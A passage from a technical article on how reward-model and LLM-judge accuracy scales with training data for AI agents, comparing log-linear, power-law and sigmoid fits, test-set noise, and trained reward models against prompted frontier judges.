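Doubling the data from 800 to 1,600 comparisons added 3 points of accuracy, doubling it from 1,600 to 3,200 added 7, and doubling it from 2,400 to 4,800 added almost 14. On a logarithmic axis, the curve bends upwards rather than flattening, which resembles the end of Gao's slow start. Gains this large can't continue for long, since another 14 points would take the judge to 96%. The number of updates grew along with the data, so the table can't show which of the two raised accuracy.

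Accuracy was also a poor guide to the judge's usefulness. Raychev and colleagues used each version of the judge to train a story-writing model, which wrote new pairs of stories for the judge to compare. The 32-billion-parameter judge then rated the results. The version from step 250 produced a better story-writing model than the more accurate version from step 300.

Judges that reasoned before answering were also more accurate than judges that answered immediately, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately trained the better writer. That result depends on which model rates the writing. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of writer, it preferred the story by the writer trained with an immediate-answer judge 42 times, close to an even split.

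### Two early plateaus

Some reward models stop improving after a few thousand examples or fewer. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses two 8-billion-parameter models. One reads a request and two answers and writes a rubric, a short list of criteria for that pair. The other applies the rubric and picks the better answer. In one example, the rubric for a brief company summary requires a complete answer with no unrequested headings. A long, impressive-looking reply that breaks off mid-sentence fails this rubric.

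A 235-billion-parameter teacher model creates the training rubrics. It analyses each answer's strengths and weaknesses, quoting the text as evidence, and condenses the differences into criteria. Liu and colleagues keep a rubric only if a judge using it picks the answer that people preferred.

They then varied the training sets for the rubric writer and the judge separately. Increasing the rubric writer's examples from 1,000 to 12,000 raised average accuracy over three benchmarks from 85.6% to 86.0%, a gain of about 0.1 points per doubling. The judge improved noticeably between 1,000 and 3,000 examples and then stayed level up to 20,000. At Bai's rate of one point per doubling, the increase from 3,000 to 20,000 would have added almost three points.

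Liu and colleagues argue that the rubric makes the judge's task much simpler, and their other results support this. Without training, the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.4% when it judged the answers directly and 85.8% when it had the rubrics. Training it on 3,000 examples raised its score to 87.0%. Most of the improvement came from the rubrics, which left little for more training data to add. The rubric writer has a similar limit because it learns to imitate its teacher, so more training is unlikely to make its rubrics much better than the teacher's.

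The other plateau comes from a much smaller model, the 1.5-billion-parameter language model in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*. It solves mathematics problems, and a probe predicts whether each answer is right. The probe is a two-layer network that reads the language model's internal activations at the end of the answer. Training changes only the probe and uses 64 sampled solutions per problem. The Brier score measures the probe's error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

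| Training problems | 56 | 112 | 224 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0833 | 0.0821 | 0.0809 | 0.0812 |

The first two doublings each lowered the score by 0.0012. Those three points fit a log-linear trend exactly, but the next doubling broke it. The total improvement was only about 3% of the starting value, so nearly all of what the probe learned came from the first 56 problems.

A small trainable part saturates early for a reason familiar from ordinary regression. The error of a fitted model has a part that more data can remove and a part that it can't:

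error ≈ limit of the model and its inputs + noise × (adjustable numbers / independent examples)

With 100 adjustable parameters and 1,000 examples, the error that more data can remove is a tenth of the noise, and with 10,000 examples it is a hundredth. After that, only a different model or better inputs will help. Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, but a small probe on fixed features comes closer to it than a language model that adjusts billions of parameters. An easier target, like CDRRM's, also leaves little error for more data to remove, because the model starts close to its limit.

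The probe plateaued, but a verifier trained on the same 224 problems did better when it could read all 64 solutions to a problem together, roughly halving the Brier score on a set of competition problems. When the researchers gave the verifier only one solution at a time, it did no better than the probe. The probe lacked information about the other solutions, and more training problems would not have supplied it.

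### What is different about agents

Agent trajectories are much longer than chat answers. Bai and colleagues' reward models mostly took inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, while most of Shum and colleagues' test trajectories are over 30 times as long and still have only one label each. The reward model must identify which of dozens of actions decided the outcome, so the slow start that Gao and colleagues saw may last longer for agents. Accuracy on agent tasks could then still be rising steeply at a training-set size where the chat curve has only a modest slope.

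Agent examples also overlap more. A conversation in Bai's data contributes about four comparisons, while a search tree in AgentRM contributes about 29 states. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for overlap of this kind:

effective examples = examples / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of examples per group and ρ is the correlation between two examples from the same group. If ρ is 0.5, AgentRM's 353,000 states are equivalent to about 23,500 independent ones.

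If every training set consisted of whole trees, this would divide all the sizes by the same number and leave the slope per doubling unchanged. If Xia and colleagues instead drew single states at random, the smallest set had hardly any overlap, and its 4,000 states amounted to about 3,400 effective ones. The effective data then grew only sevenfold between the smallest and largest sets, not 88-fold. The gain of 3.9 points would be about 1.4 per effective doubling instead of 0.6, and data from new tasks could help more than AgentRM's curve suggests. This result depends heavily on the value of ρ, which is a guess.

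A reward model's accuracy depends on the agent whose attempts it scores. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when both replies were good. One reason is that good replies get similar scores, and a well-calibrated model is right only 62% of the time when two scores differ by half a point. As an agent improves, more of its attempts will have similar scores, so a curve measured on the old agent's attempts will overstate the reward model's accuracy on the improved agent's attempts.

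Bai and colleagues also collected new comparisons from their latest chatbots about once a week and retrained the reward model on them. The reward model's scores still overestimated how much people preferred the later versions. Much of the gap arose because the chatbot had written only the last reply in the conversations used for scoring, while in the live tests the competing chatbots had also written all the earlier replies. Agent tasks always resemble the live tests in this way, because an agent's earlier actions determine the web page or files it faces next.

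Chat and forum data are also more varied, covering thousands of subjects, whereas AgentRM's training data covers three environments. WorldPM compares models trained on 800,000 pairs from each source, and its results suggest that less variety may not reduce accuracy much. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3% on a general benchmark and 75.0% on a second, compared with 84.4% and 72.5% for a model trained on all of StackExchange. A model trained on Reddit, which covers at least as many subjects as StackExchange, scored only 77.0% and 60.7%.

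Training data from a narrow source can evidently teach general standards for a good answer, but agents also need to know what their actions do, which varies between environments. AgentRM trained three reward models on a single environment each. Two of them helped in environments they had not trained on, while the third slightly hurt performance in one such environment.

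## How to tell a log-linear trend from saturation

Xia and colleagues describe AgentRM's growth as log-linear with no signs of saturation, but they report no fitted equation or comparison with other curves. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, lists several other papers that show a line of best fit without explaining how it was obtained. Such a line is weak evidence of a log-linear trend if curves that bend also pass through the same points, as many do when there are only four points.

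### Four candidate curves

| Curve | Formula | What each further doubling of the data adds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | y = a + b log D | The same number of points |
| Square root of the logarithm | y = a + b √(log D) | Slightly fewer points each time, with no ceiling |
| Power law towards a ceiling | y = C − A × D^(−α) | 2^(−α) times the previous gain |
| Sigmoid in log D | y = F + (C − F) / (1 + (D_mid/D)^β) | More and more at first, then less and less |

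Here y is the score and D the amount of data. C is the ceiling, F is the score of a reward model that has learned nothing, and D_mid is the amount of data at which the score is halfway from F to C.

The last two curves belong to one family. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, proposed a formula that, rewritten for accuracy instead of error, is

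(C − y) / (y − F)^k = A × D^(−α).

The formula is meant to also fit results from small datasets, where a model barely beats guessing. Setting k to 0 gives the power law, and setting it to 1 gives the sigmoid. In a simulation with a fifth of the labels flipped at random, a simple classifier first stayed near chance, then improved quickly, and only then followed a power law. The plain power law extrapolated well only when fitted to that last stage. Gao and colleagues' reward models also started slowly, needing about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance.

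A log-linear trend has to end by a score of 100, but it could continue well beyond any practical dataset. At AgentRM's apparent rate of 0.6 points per doubling, the average would reach 100 after another 64 doublings, or about 6 × 10²⁴ states. The score of oracle selection among the same five attempts is a tighter limit. If that score were 70, the trend would have to flatten before 6 billion states, which is still far more than anyone is likely to collect.

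The sigmoid is the hardest of the bending curves to rule out, because its middle is nearly straight. Its slope is

dy / d(ln D) = β × (C − F) × p × (1 − p),

where p is the fraction of the way from F to C. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the midpoint and 0.19 at the quarter and three-quarter marks, so the slope varies by only a quarter over the middle half of the climb. If β is 0.5, that half spans an 81-fold range of data, about as wide as AgentRM's 88-fold range. A straight line joining its two ends is never off by more than 1% of the distance from floor to ceiling. If that distance is 20 points, the largest error is 0.2 points.

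### Five curves through AgentRM's two known scores

AgentRM's two known scores are 57.6 with 4,000 states and 61.5, presumably with all 353,000. Suppose the ceiling is 65. The gap to the ceiling then shrinks from 7.4 points to 3.5, and the exponent of the power law is

α = ln(7.4 / 3.5) / ln(353,000 / 4,000) ≈ 0.17.

The table compares this curve with four others that pass through the same two scores. The sigmoid has a floor of 50 and a ceiling of 70.

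| States | Log-linear | √log D | Sigmoid | Power law, ceiling 65 | Power law, ceiling 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| 48,000 | 59.8 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| 196,000 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| 353,000 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| 3.53 million | 63.5 | 63.2 | 63.4 | 62.6 | 61.8 |
| 35.3 million | 65.5 | 64.8 | 65.1 | 63.4 | 61.9 |

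At the two sizes in between, the curves differ by at most one point, even though the last one has almost stopped rising by 353,000 states. But to reach a score of 63, a developer would need about 2 million states if growth is log-linear and 10 million if the ceiling is 65, while no amount of data would be enough if the ceiling is 62.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on which training set produced the 61.5. If it was the set of 48,000 states, the exponent for a ceiling of 65 would be 0.30. The log-linear curve and the power law would then differ by about 0.3 points at 16,000 states, 1.9 at 480,000 and 4.6 at 4.8 million. The curves would diverge with fewer states, but still mostly outside the range of the data.

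In larger scaling studies, too, curves that fit the data almost equally well can give very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for all the curves that fit a set of measurements almost equally well. In a synthetic example, they found two power laws with fitting errors within 1% of the best possible. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, the two differed 75-fold in how much computation a model would need to reach a given loss. On four published datasets, the curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's answer differed 14-fold to 146-fold. They conclude that a forecast should cover the whole family of near-best curves, because the software's settings partly determine which one it returns.

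A high correlation with the logarithm of data or training steps doesn't rule out saturation either, because almost any curve that keeps rising would have one. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on successful trajectories and, like Xia and colleagues, reported log-linear improvement with no saturation. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.88 to 0.97 between the success rate and the logarithm of the number of training steps. But the curve with a ceiling of 62 in the table above also has a correlation of 0.97 with the logarithm of the number of states, calculated at AgentRM's four training-set sizes.

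### How many test tasks it takes to see a bend

The standard error of an average score is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For a pass-or-fail task with a success rate near 60%, the standard deviation is about 0.49, and partial credit usually makes it smaller. With AgentRM's 741 test tasks and a standard deviation between 0.4 and 0.5, the standard error is 1.5 to 1.8 points, which is larger than any difference between the five curves within the measured range.

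Paired comparisons reduce the noise. All the reward models on a curve choose among attempts at the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the others. Comparing two reward models task by task removes this shared difficulty:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, across more than 100,000 pairs of language models, the standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of a single score. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 1.4 times as large. By this rule, AgentRM's 3.9-point rise from the smallest training set to the largest has a standard error of about 1.65 points. The rise is 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real, but its shape is hard to determine with so little precision.

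Averaging over repeated attempts helps even more than pairing. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. An unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points to be significant at the 5% level, and a paired one needs 8. Pairing and averaging together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

Researchers can average a reward model's best-of-n success with little compute, because they can reuse the agent's attempts. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task, the reward model ranks them, and only the first- and third-ranked attempts succeed. The reward model would choose the first-ranked attempt in three of the six possible pairs and the third-ranked in one, so the expected best-of-2 success is 4/6. With 64 stored attempts per task, researchers can average best-of-5 success over every possible set of five without running the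 agent again.

A bend is harder to detect than a rise because it is a difference between two gains. Suppose a team measures scores y₁, y₂ and y₃ at D, kD and k²D examples, so that each step multiplies the data by the same factor. A log-linear trend makes the two gains equal, and

bend = (y₃ − y₂) − (y₂ − y₁)

should be zero. With independent scores, its standard error is √6, or about 2.4, times that of one score. If Wang's rule of thumb holds for every pair of scores, the factor falls to √3, or about 1.7. For AgentRM this gives a standard error of 2.9 points. Between 4,000 and 353,000 states, the curve with a ceiling of 62 has a bend of −1.9 points and the curve with a ceiling of 65 has one of −0.7. AgentRM's test could not have detected either.

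With a standard deviation of 0.45, about 5,600 test tasks would reduce the standard error of one score to 0.6 points. The paired standard error of the bend would then be about 1.0, just enough to detect the lower ceiling. Detecting the ceiling of 65 over the same range would take about 47,000 tasks. A wider range of training data would reduce that number. If the largest set had 35 million states, the same curve would have a bend of −2.1 points, and 5,600 tasks would be enough.

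These estimates treat tasks as independent samples, but AgentRM's tasks come from only nine environments. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. For predicting performance in new environments, the number of environments matters more than the number of tasks. The explicit reward model beats greedy by an average of 9.0 points, with the nine environments weighted equally. Variation between environments gives this average a standard error of 3.4 points, and testing more tasks in the same environments would not reduce that by much.

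### A square-root-of-log law for reward models

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a curve from theory before fitting it. The curve describes how much reward an AI system can gain from M comparisons between pairs of answers. The derivation treats the true rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

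M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, whose expected reward is therefore just the average. Only a fraction p of the compared answers suit a new prompt, which leaves about 2pM on average. A selector can do no better than pick the best of these, and the largest of n normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln n) in expectation. Therefore

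gain ≤ σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

A developer could nearly reach this limit by using all M comparisons to rank about √(2M) answers against one another, then choosing the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. For very large M, this method's gain is smaller than the limit by only a factor of √2. Random errors in the comparisons don't change the form of the result.

If every answer suits every prompt, doubling M from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the limit by 0.17σ, and doubling it from 1 million to 2 million raises it by 0.13σ. The gain per doubling shrinks so slowly that the curve would look log-linear on most charts.

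The derivation leaves out a neural reward model's main function, which is generalising from answers it has seen to new ones. The fraction p represents some of this, but the theory doesn't predict how p depends on the model or the data. The formula is therefore better treated as a plausible shape to test than as a proven limit for real reward models.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the large model. The smaller models then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each training-set size, they recorded the true reward of the selected answers at the number of candidates where it was highest.

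For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M gave an R² of 0.992, meaning it explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training-set sizes. Log M gave 0.990, the square root of M gave 0.803, and M itself gave 0.571. A statistical test found no difference between the first two (p = 1.000). When the researchers randomly flipped 33.6% of the labels, log M fitted this model slightly better, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951. With error-free labels, the square root of log M fitted the two larger models better than log M did, with p-values below 0.05.

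The first two curves are hard to tell apart because, if they start and end at the same points, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise, even over a 500-fold increase in data.

None of the four formulas has a ceiling, so the comparison doesn't test for saturation. True reward in this experiment also has no maximum, unlike a success rate. And choosing the best number of candidates at each size removes a limit that AgentRM's experiment has. Even a perfect reward model gains only 1.16σ on average when it picks the best of five normal draws, so a best-of-5 curve must level off no matter how much training data is used.

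### A sigmoid law for agents that learn on the job

ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, found a clear bend in a different kind of learning curve. The horizontal axis is how long an agent has worked on a task, not the amount of reward-model data. Five frontier models each made three 12-hour attempts at 134 tasks, including scientific analysis, large software projects and mathematical proofs. The agents could submit work, receive feedback and try again. The researchers averaged the best score so far over all the tasks and fitted

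S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

which is the sigmoid from the first table with a floor of zero.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight. The first doubling of time added 6.7 points and the second added 4.1. If the trend were log-linear, each doubling would have added the same amount. Over all the runs, some of which lasted 72 hours, the typical error was 0.39 points for a sigmoid curve and 0.72 for a log-linear one.

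The log-linear curve had two adjustable parameters and the sigmoid had three, which gives the sigmoid an advantage in fitting the data. Three other S-shaped curves, each with three parameters, had errors of 0.40, almost as low as the sigmoid's. The measurements are therefore good evidence that the curve bends, but only weak evidence that it follows the sigmoid's formula.

The researchers also fitted the sigmoid to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the rest of the 12-hour run. The error was below one point for every model. This is a better test than a fit to all the data, although 6.5 to 12 hours is less than one doubling, and a best-so-far score cannot fall.

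*EdgeBench* explains the shape by treating each task as a network of connected parts. Parts that the agent has already solved help it with the unsolved parts next to them. If x is the share of the task solved, progress is proportional both to x, the source of help, and to 1 − x, the work that remains:

dx / d(ln t) = β × x × (1 − x)

The solution is the sigmoid, and the logarithm comes from the theory's assumption that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed. ByteDance Seed expects the law to fail when one bottleneck holds up a whole task, or when tasks reach their midpoints at very different times. Single tasks often show long plateaus and sudden jumps, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many tasks.

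Reward-model training might follow a similar pattern, with early learning making later learning easier, but this experiment provides no evidence of that. It is useful here as a comparison because repeated runs and frequent scoring made the bend visible, whereas AgentRM's curve has only four points and no error bars.

### What else can change the shape of a curve

**Errors in the test labels** lower both the slope and the ceiling. If a fraction e of the labels in a pairwise test are wrong at random, then

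measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy.

If a fraction e of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect model scores 1 − e. With e = 0.1, a true gain of 2 points appears as 1.6. Since measured accuracy is a linear function of true accuracy, random errors cannot by themselves bend a straight curve. Systematic errors are a bigger problem. If the same overly strict unit tests produce both the training and the test labels, the reward model can learn to reproduce their mistakes, and its measured accuracy can rise above 1 − e while its true accuracy falls.

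**The oracle ceiling** limits any measure based on best-of-N, and it moves with N. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) covers 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers to each. The gap between the reward model's choice and the oracle's often widened as N grew, and in some settings accuracy rose and then fell. Researchers can make curves easier to compare by reporting

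share captured = (selected − random) / (oracle − random).

If random choice among AgentRM's five attempts scored 52 and oracle selection scored 70, AgentRM would close 31% of the gap between them with the smallest training set and 53% with the largest. Both scores are assumptions, so the actual percentages are unknown.

A reward model's accuracy can plateau where a larger model's would keep rising, as WorldPM's objective tests showed. The curve for one reward model therefore cannot show whether a plateau comes from the data or from the model's size.

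Training steps usually increase with the amount of data, so some of the improvement could come from longer training. AgentRM was trained in batches of 96 states, with two passes through the data. If those settings applied at every size, the model trained for about 83 steps on the smallest set and about 7,350 on the largest. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, 600 comparisons correspond to one step, and 300,000 comparisons correspond to 500 steps. Fu and colleagues plot their results against training steps. Their agents went through about 13,000 trajectories five times in batches of 128, so a full run took about 500 steps, and after about the first 100 the agents were seeing the same trajectories again.

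Changes in **data composition** can bend a curve up or down, which may explain why the accuracy of Li and colleagues' tool-calling model peaked at 30,000 pairs. The flattening that Shum and colleagues saw after 25,000 trajectories is easier to interpret because they kept the mix roughly constant.

**The unit counted** may matter most for agents. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, separated three ways of adding data when training an agent: more environments, more tasks and more trajectories for each combination of the two. They varied one at a time over a 32-fold range and fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of the success rate. In their main setting, an 8-billion-parameter agent solving mathematics problems with code, the results were:

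| What grows | Exponent | Reduction in removable loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Trajectories | 0.11 | 7% |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and type of task. The numbers depend on what counts as an environment. Outside mathematics, the researchers separated new worlds, such as a different code repository or website, from new structures, such as a different set of tools in the same world. The exponents were 0.44 for new worlds, 0.28 for new structures and 0.07 when only the content changed, such as another issue in the same repository. With few environments, adding tasks barely helped.

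He et al. studied the data used to train agents, not reward models. They compared rewards given only at the end of an attempt with rewards that also scored intermediate steps. Scoring the intermediate steps helped as much as having 1.4 to 2.1 times as many trajectories, though they explicitly claim no scaling law for rewards. Their exponents can't be applied to AgentRM, but the exponents do suggest that its curve, which seems to be based on adding states from the same three environments, could flatten while a curve based on adding environments kept rising.

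### A test that could separate the curves

A more conclusive experiment would need these steps:

1. Split the tasks into training and test sets before collecting any attempts, and keep some environments entirely for testing. All the states from one search tree belong on the same side of the split.
2. Build nested training sets, each twice as large as the last and containing all of it, by adding whole tasks. Keep the mix of environments, agents and successes constant. A second series should hold the tasks fixed and add more states for each one.
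3. Control the length of training, either by giving every model the same number of updates or by tuning it on validation data at each size. He and colleagues used 1,000 updates at every point when they varied environments or tasks.
4. Train at least three models at each size, with different random seeds and different draws of tasks. Pötzsch and colleagues' tool-calling accuracy varied by a full point between training sets of equal size, which is more than AgentRM's apparent gain from a doubling.
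5. Score every model on the same stored attempts. Report pairwise accuracy and AUC as well as best-of-N for several values of N, along with random choice and oracle selection.
6. Fit all the candidate curves to the smaller training sets, publish their forecasts for the largest ones, and only then train on those.

The last step is the most important, because the curve that fits best often doesn't predict best. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and fitted power laws with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40. The curves nearly overlapped. An exponent of −0.24 gave the best fit, but −0.40 gave the best forecast beyond a billion examples. A more flexible formula also tends to fit better simply because it has more numbers to adjust. Raychev and colleagues, who fitted six coefficients to 16 results without repeated runs, warn that their formula's high R²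 doesn't establish a general law.

Judging formulas by their forecasts also changes which ones look best. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) introduced a curve of several smoothly joined power-law segments and compared it with Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' formula and three simpler ones. The segmented curve forecast best on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. A curve can therefore bend more than once, and a plateau may be temporary.

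He et al. accurately forecast the success rate of a larger agent. They fitted their formulas to agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters at four levels of computation, then used them to plan a run with a 14-billion-parameter agent and four times the highest of those levels of computation. They predicted a success rate of 51.7% ± 1.6 points, and three runs averaged 51.3%.

For a reward model, the forecasts should extend at least tenfold beyond the fitted sizes. In the AgentRM example, after a tenfold extension, the log-linear curve differs from the power law with a ceiling of 65 by only 0.9 points, and from the one with a ceiling of 62 by 1.7. Researchers could estimate the uncertainty by resampling the test tasks many times and recalculating each curve's prediction error. If the log-linear forecast has the smallest error in nearly all the resamples, the trend has held over that range. If several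 curves predict equally well, researchers can report the range of their forecasts for the next dataset a developer might buy.

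## Small labelled datasets compared with prompted LLM judges

Instead of paying for another dataset, a developer can prompt a language model to judge the attempts. In AgentRM's test, a reward model trained on about 4,000 states scored 57.6 when it chose among five attempts, and a prompted judge scored 52.1. By the rule of thumb applied to AgentRM's curve, the standard error of such a difference is about 1.65 points, so the 5.5-point gap is probably real for these nine environments. The gap could be larger or smaller with a judge set up differently from the one Xia and colleagues used.

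### AgentRM's judge read five attempts at once

The judge was LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct (April 2024), the same model that Xia and colleagues fine-tuned into the reward model. Its prompt contained the task, the goal and all five attempts, and its output was the number of the best attempt, from 1 to 5. The researchers didn't have it score each attempt separately because tied scores would leave no winner.

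Five long attempts may not fit into the model's input. Xia and colleagues mention that, as the number of candidates grows, text beyond the token limit gets cut off. They don't say whether this already happened with five, but the judge did worst where attempts are long:

| Environment | Average turns | Judge's best-of-5 score minus greedy |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 3 | −2.2 |
| Maze | 4.3 | +20.0 |
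| ToolQuery | 5 | +7.0 |
| ALFWorld | 6 | +7.9 |
| ToolOperation | 6 | +0.3 |
| BabyAI | 10 | +6.2 |
| SciWorld | 15 | −19.2 |
| Jericho | 20 | −2.2 |
| PDDL | 20 | −14.8 |

Truncation can't be the whole explanation, because the implicit reward model also fell well below greedy on SciWorld and PDDL, even though it doesn't process five attempts together. The sampled attempts in those environments may have been worse than the greedy one.

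Overall, the judge scored 0.6 points below greedy's 52.7, and Xia and colleagues conclude that an 8-billion-parameter model can't guide an agent effectively without training. That conclusion depends heavily on SciWorld. Without it, the judge beats greedy by about 2 points, weighted by the number of tasks. It's also unclear how much the judge contributed, because there is no score for random choice. If random choice scored 49, for example, the judge would have added 3 points and the small reward model almost 9, though the gap between them would still be 5.5 points.

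The judge did no better with the fine-tuned agent in the three training environments, lowering the score by 0.9 points on WebShop, 6.7 on ALFWorld and 4.3 on SciWorld. On ALFWorld, the explicit reward model raised the score by 23 points, so the attempts usually included a good one.

The judge and the reward model share a base model, but they had different inputs as well as different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. A fairer judge would read one attempt at a time and score it by the probability of a "yes", as the coding reward models do. This format needs no training, its scores would rarely tie, and the other four attempts would no longer take up space in the judge's context. Some of the 5.5-point difference might disappear with such a judge.

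### Pairwise accuracy in six unseen environments

In a second test, which gave the judge input that was easier to handle, Xia and colleagues paired states whose progress towards the goal differed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge saw both states together, while the reward model scored each separately.

| Environment | Prompted judge | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 65.7% | 77.0% |
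| Jericho | 46.0% | 64.9% |
| PDDL | 70.7% | 65.4% |
| Maze | 65.8% | 94.7% |
| ToolQuery | 81.4% | 72.9% |
| ToolOperation | 42.1% | 57.9% |
| *Simple average* | 62.0% | 72.1% |

The reward model did better than the judge in four environments and worse in two. On ToolQuery, the judge was also ahead in best-of-5 selection, 83.1 to 82.1, a difference of less than one task out of 60. Xia and colleagues suggest that judges do better on tool tasks because these are simpler, with fewer possible actions. But the judge scored below 50% on ToolOperation, the other tool environment.

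PDDL is the odd case. The judge ordered more pairs correctly than the reward model, but its best-of-5 choices scored 22.9, compared with 33.3 for the reward model's. Truncation could explain this, since two states fit into the input more easily than five full attempts. The five attempts may also have often differed by less than 0.3, so that selection required finer distinctions than the pairwise test did.

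These accuracies presumably belong to the reward model trained on all the data, so only the best-of-5 average supports the claim about small datasets.

### 30,000 tool-calling pairs against frontier judges

An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is a weak baseline. Li and colleagues compared their tool-calling reward models with much stronger judges. The table shows weighted accuracy on their 2,983 test pairs.

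| Model | Training as a reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking (July 2025) | none | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | none | 59.0% |
| o3 (April 2025) | none | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | none | 59.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | none | 64.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward (2024) | 2.4 million general pairs | 71.2% |
| ToolRM, from Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30,000 tool-calling pairs | 71.9% |

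Training a small model improved accuracy more than prompting a much stronger one. Claude Sonnet 4 beat the untrained 4-billion-parameter model by 6.6 points, while training that small model added 14.3 points. Li and colleagues trained three other small models on the same pairs, and these reached 66.9% to 68.9%, also above every prompted judge.

The comparison with InternLM2-7B-Reward is less direct because that model gives each response a single score. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time, compared with 25% for ToolRM and the judges, which must choose correctly with the responses in both orders. ToolRM's 71.9% could correspond to anything from 71.9% to 85.9% in a single order, depending on whether it failed the remaining pairs in both orders or only one, so it is probably the better model overall. InternLM2 scored higher on tasks with several turns (61.2%, compared with 52.1%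 for ToolRM), but the scoring rule alone could account for that gap.

A developer can also use a ready-made reward model on tool calls instead of labelling data or prompting a judge. InternLM2, for example, was trained on dialogue, code and mathematics, with 80 times as many pairs as ToolRM.

Training also reduced the compute the small model needed. Li and colleagues had the model criticise an agent's tool calls so that the agent could correct them. The trained critic wrote 1,111 tokens on average, down from 3,211 before training, and the agent's accuracy after correction was 2.0 points higher.

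### 40,000 web steps against GPT-4o

In *WEB-SHEPHERD*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to score a web agent's individual steps. Human experts wrote the instructions and demonstrated the tasks. For each step, the researchers sampled other actions from various agents as the rejected alternatives, yielding about 40,000 preference pairs. The reward model first writes a checklist of subgoals, such as finding a product and filtering the results. It then estimates how far an action completes each item, counting "in progress" as half.

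In the main test, a model ranks five possible actions at each step, and a trajectory counts as correct only if the expert's action comes first at every step. On tasks from the WebArena benchmark, GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4o mini (July 2024) each got 15% of trajectories right, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B (early 2025) got 5%. The trained models got 60% and 85%. All of these models had a checklist and text input.

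The models differ less in per-step accuracy than in these trajectory scores, which require a correct choice at every step. The set has 69 steps, and every score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 trajectories of three or four steps each. If errors at different steps were independent, a score of 85% would correspond to choosing correctly at 95% of steps, and a score of 15% would correspond to 58%. That is still a large gap. There is also a large gap on a bigger set, where the larger trained model got 61.2% of trajectories right on tasks from unfamiliar kinds of website and the best prompted model got 12.4%.

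The prompt also affects how well an LLM judge ranks actions. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the position of the correct action, so a random order of five actions scores 45.7%. Adding a checklist raised GPT-4o mini's score on the WebArena tasks from 34.4%, which is worse than a random order, to 60.0%. The larger trained model scored 97.8%, so the checklist closed 40% of the gap without any training.

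Kim and colleagues then used the models to guide live agents on 165 tasks. At each step the agent proposed five actions and took the highest-scoring one.

| Guide | GPT-4o mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, no checklist | 15.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini, checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Trained, 3 billion parameters | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 34.5% | 39.4% |

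The weak judge harmed the stronger agent in this test, which didn't include a strong judge. Kim and colleagues estimate that a search over WebArena's 812 tasks with GPT-4o would cost about $14,000, or $17 per task. They estimate that their 3-billion-parameter model costs about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. That estimate includes processor rental but not the cost of the experts who wrote and demonstrated the tasks or the ten people who checked their work.

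### Judges accept unfinished tasks

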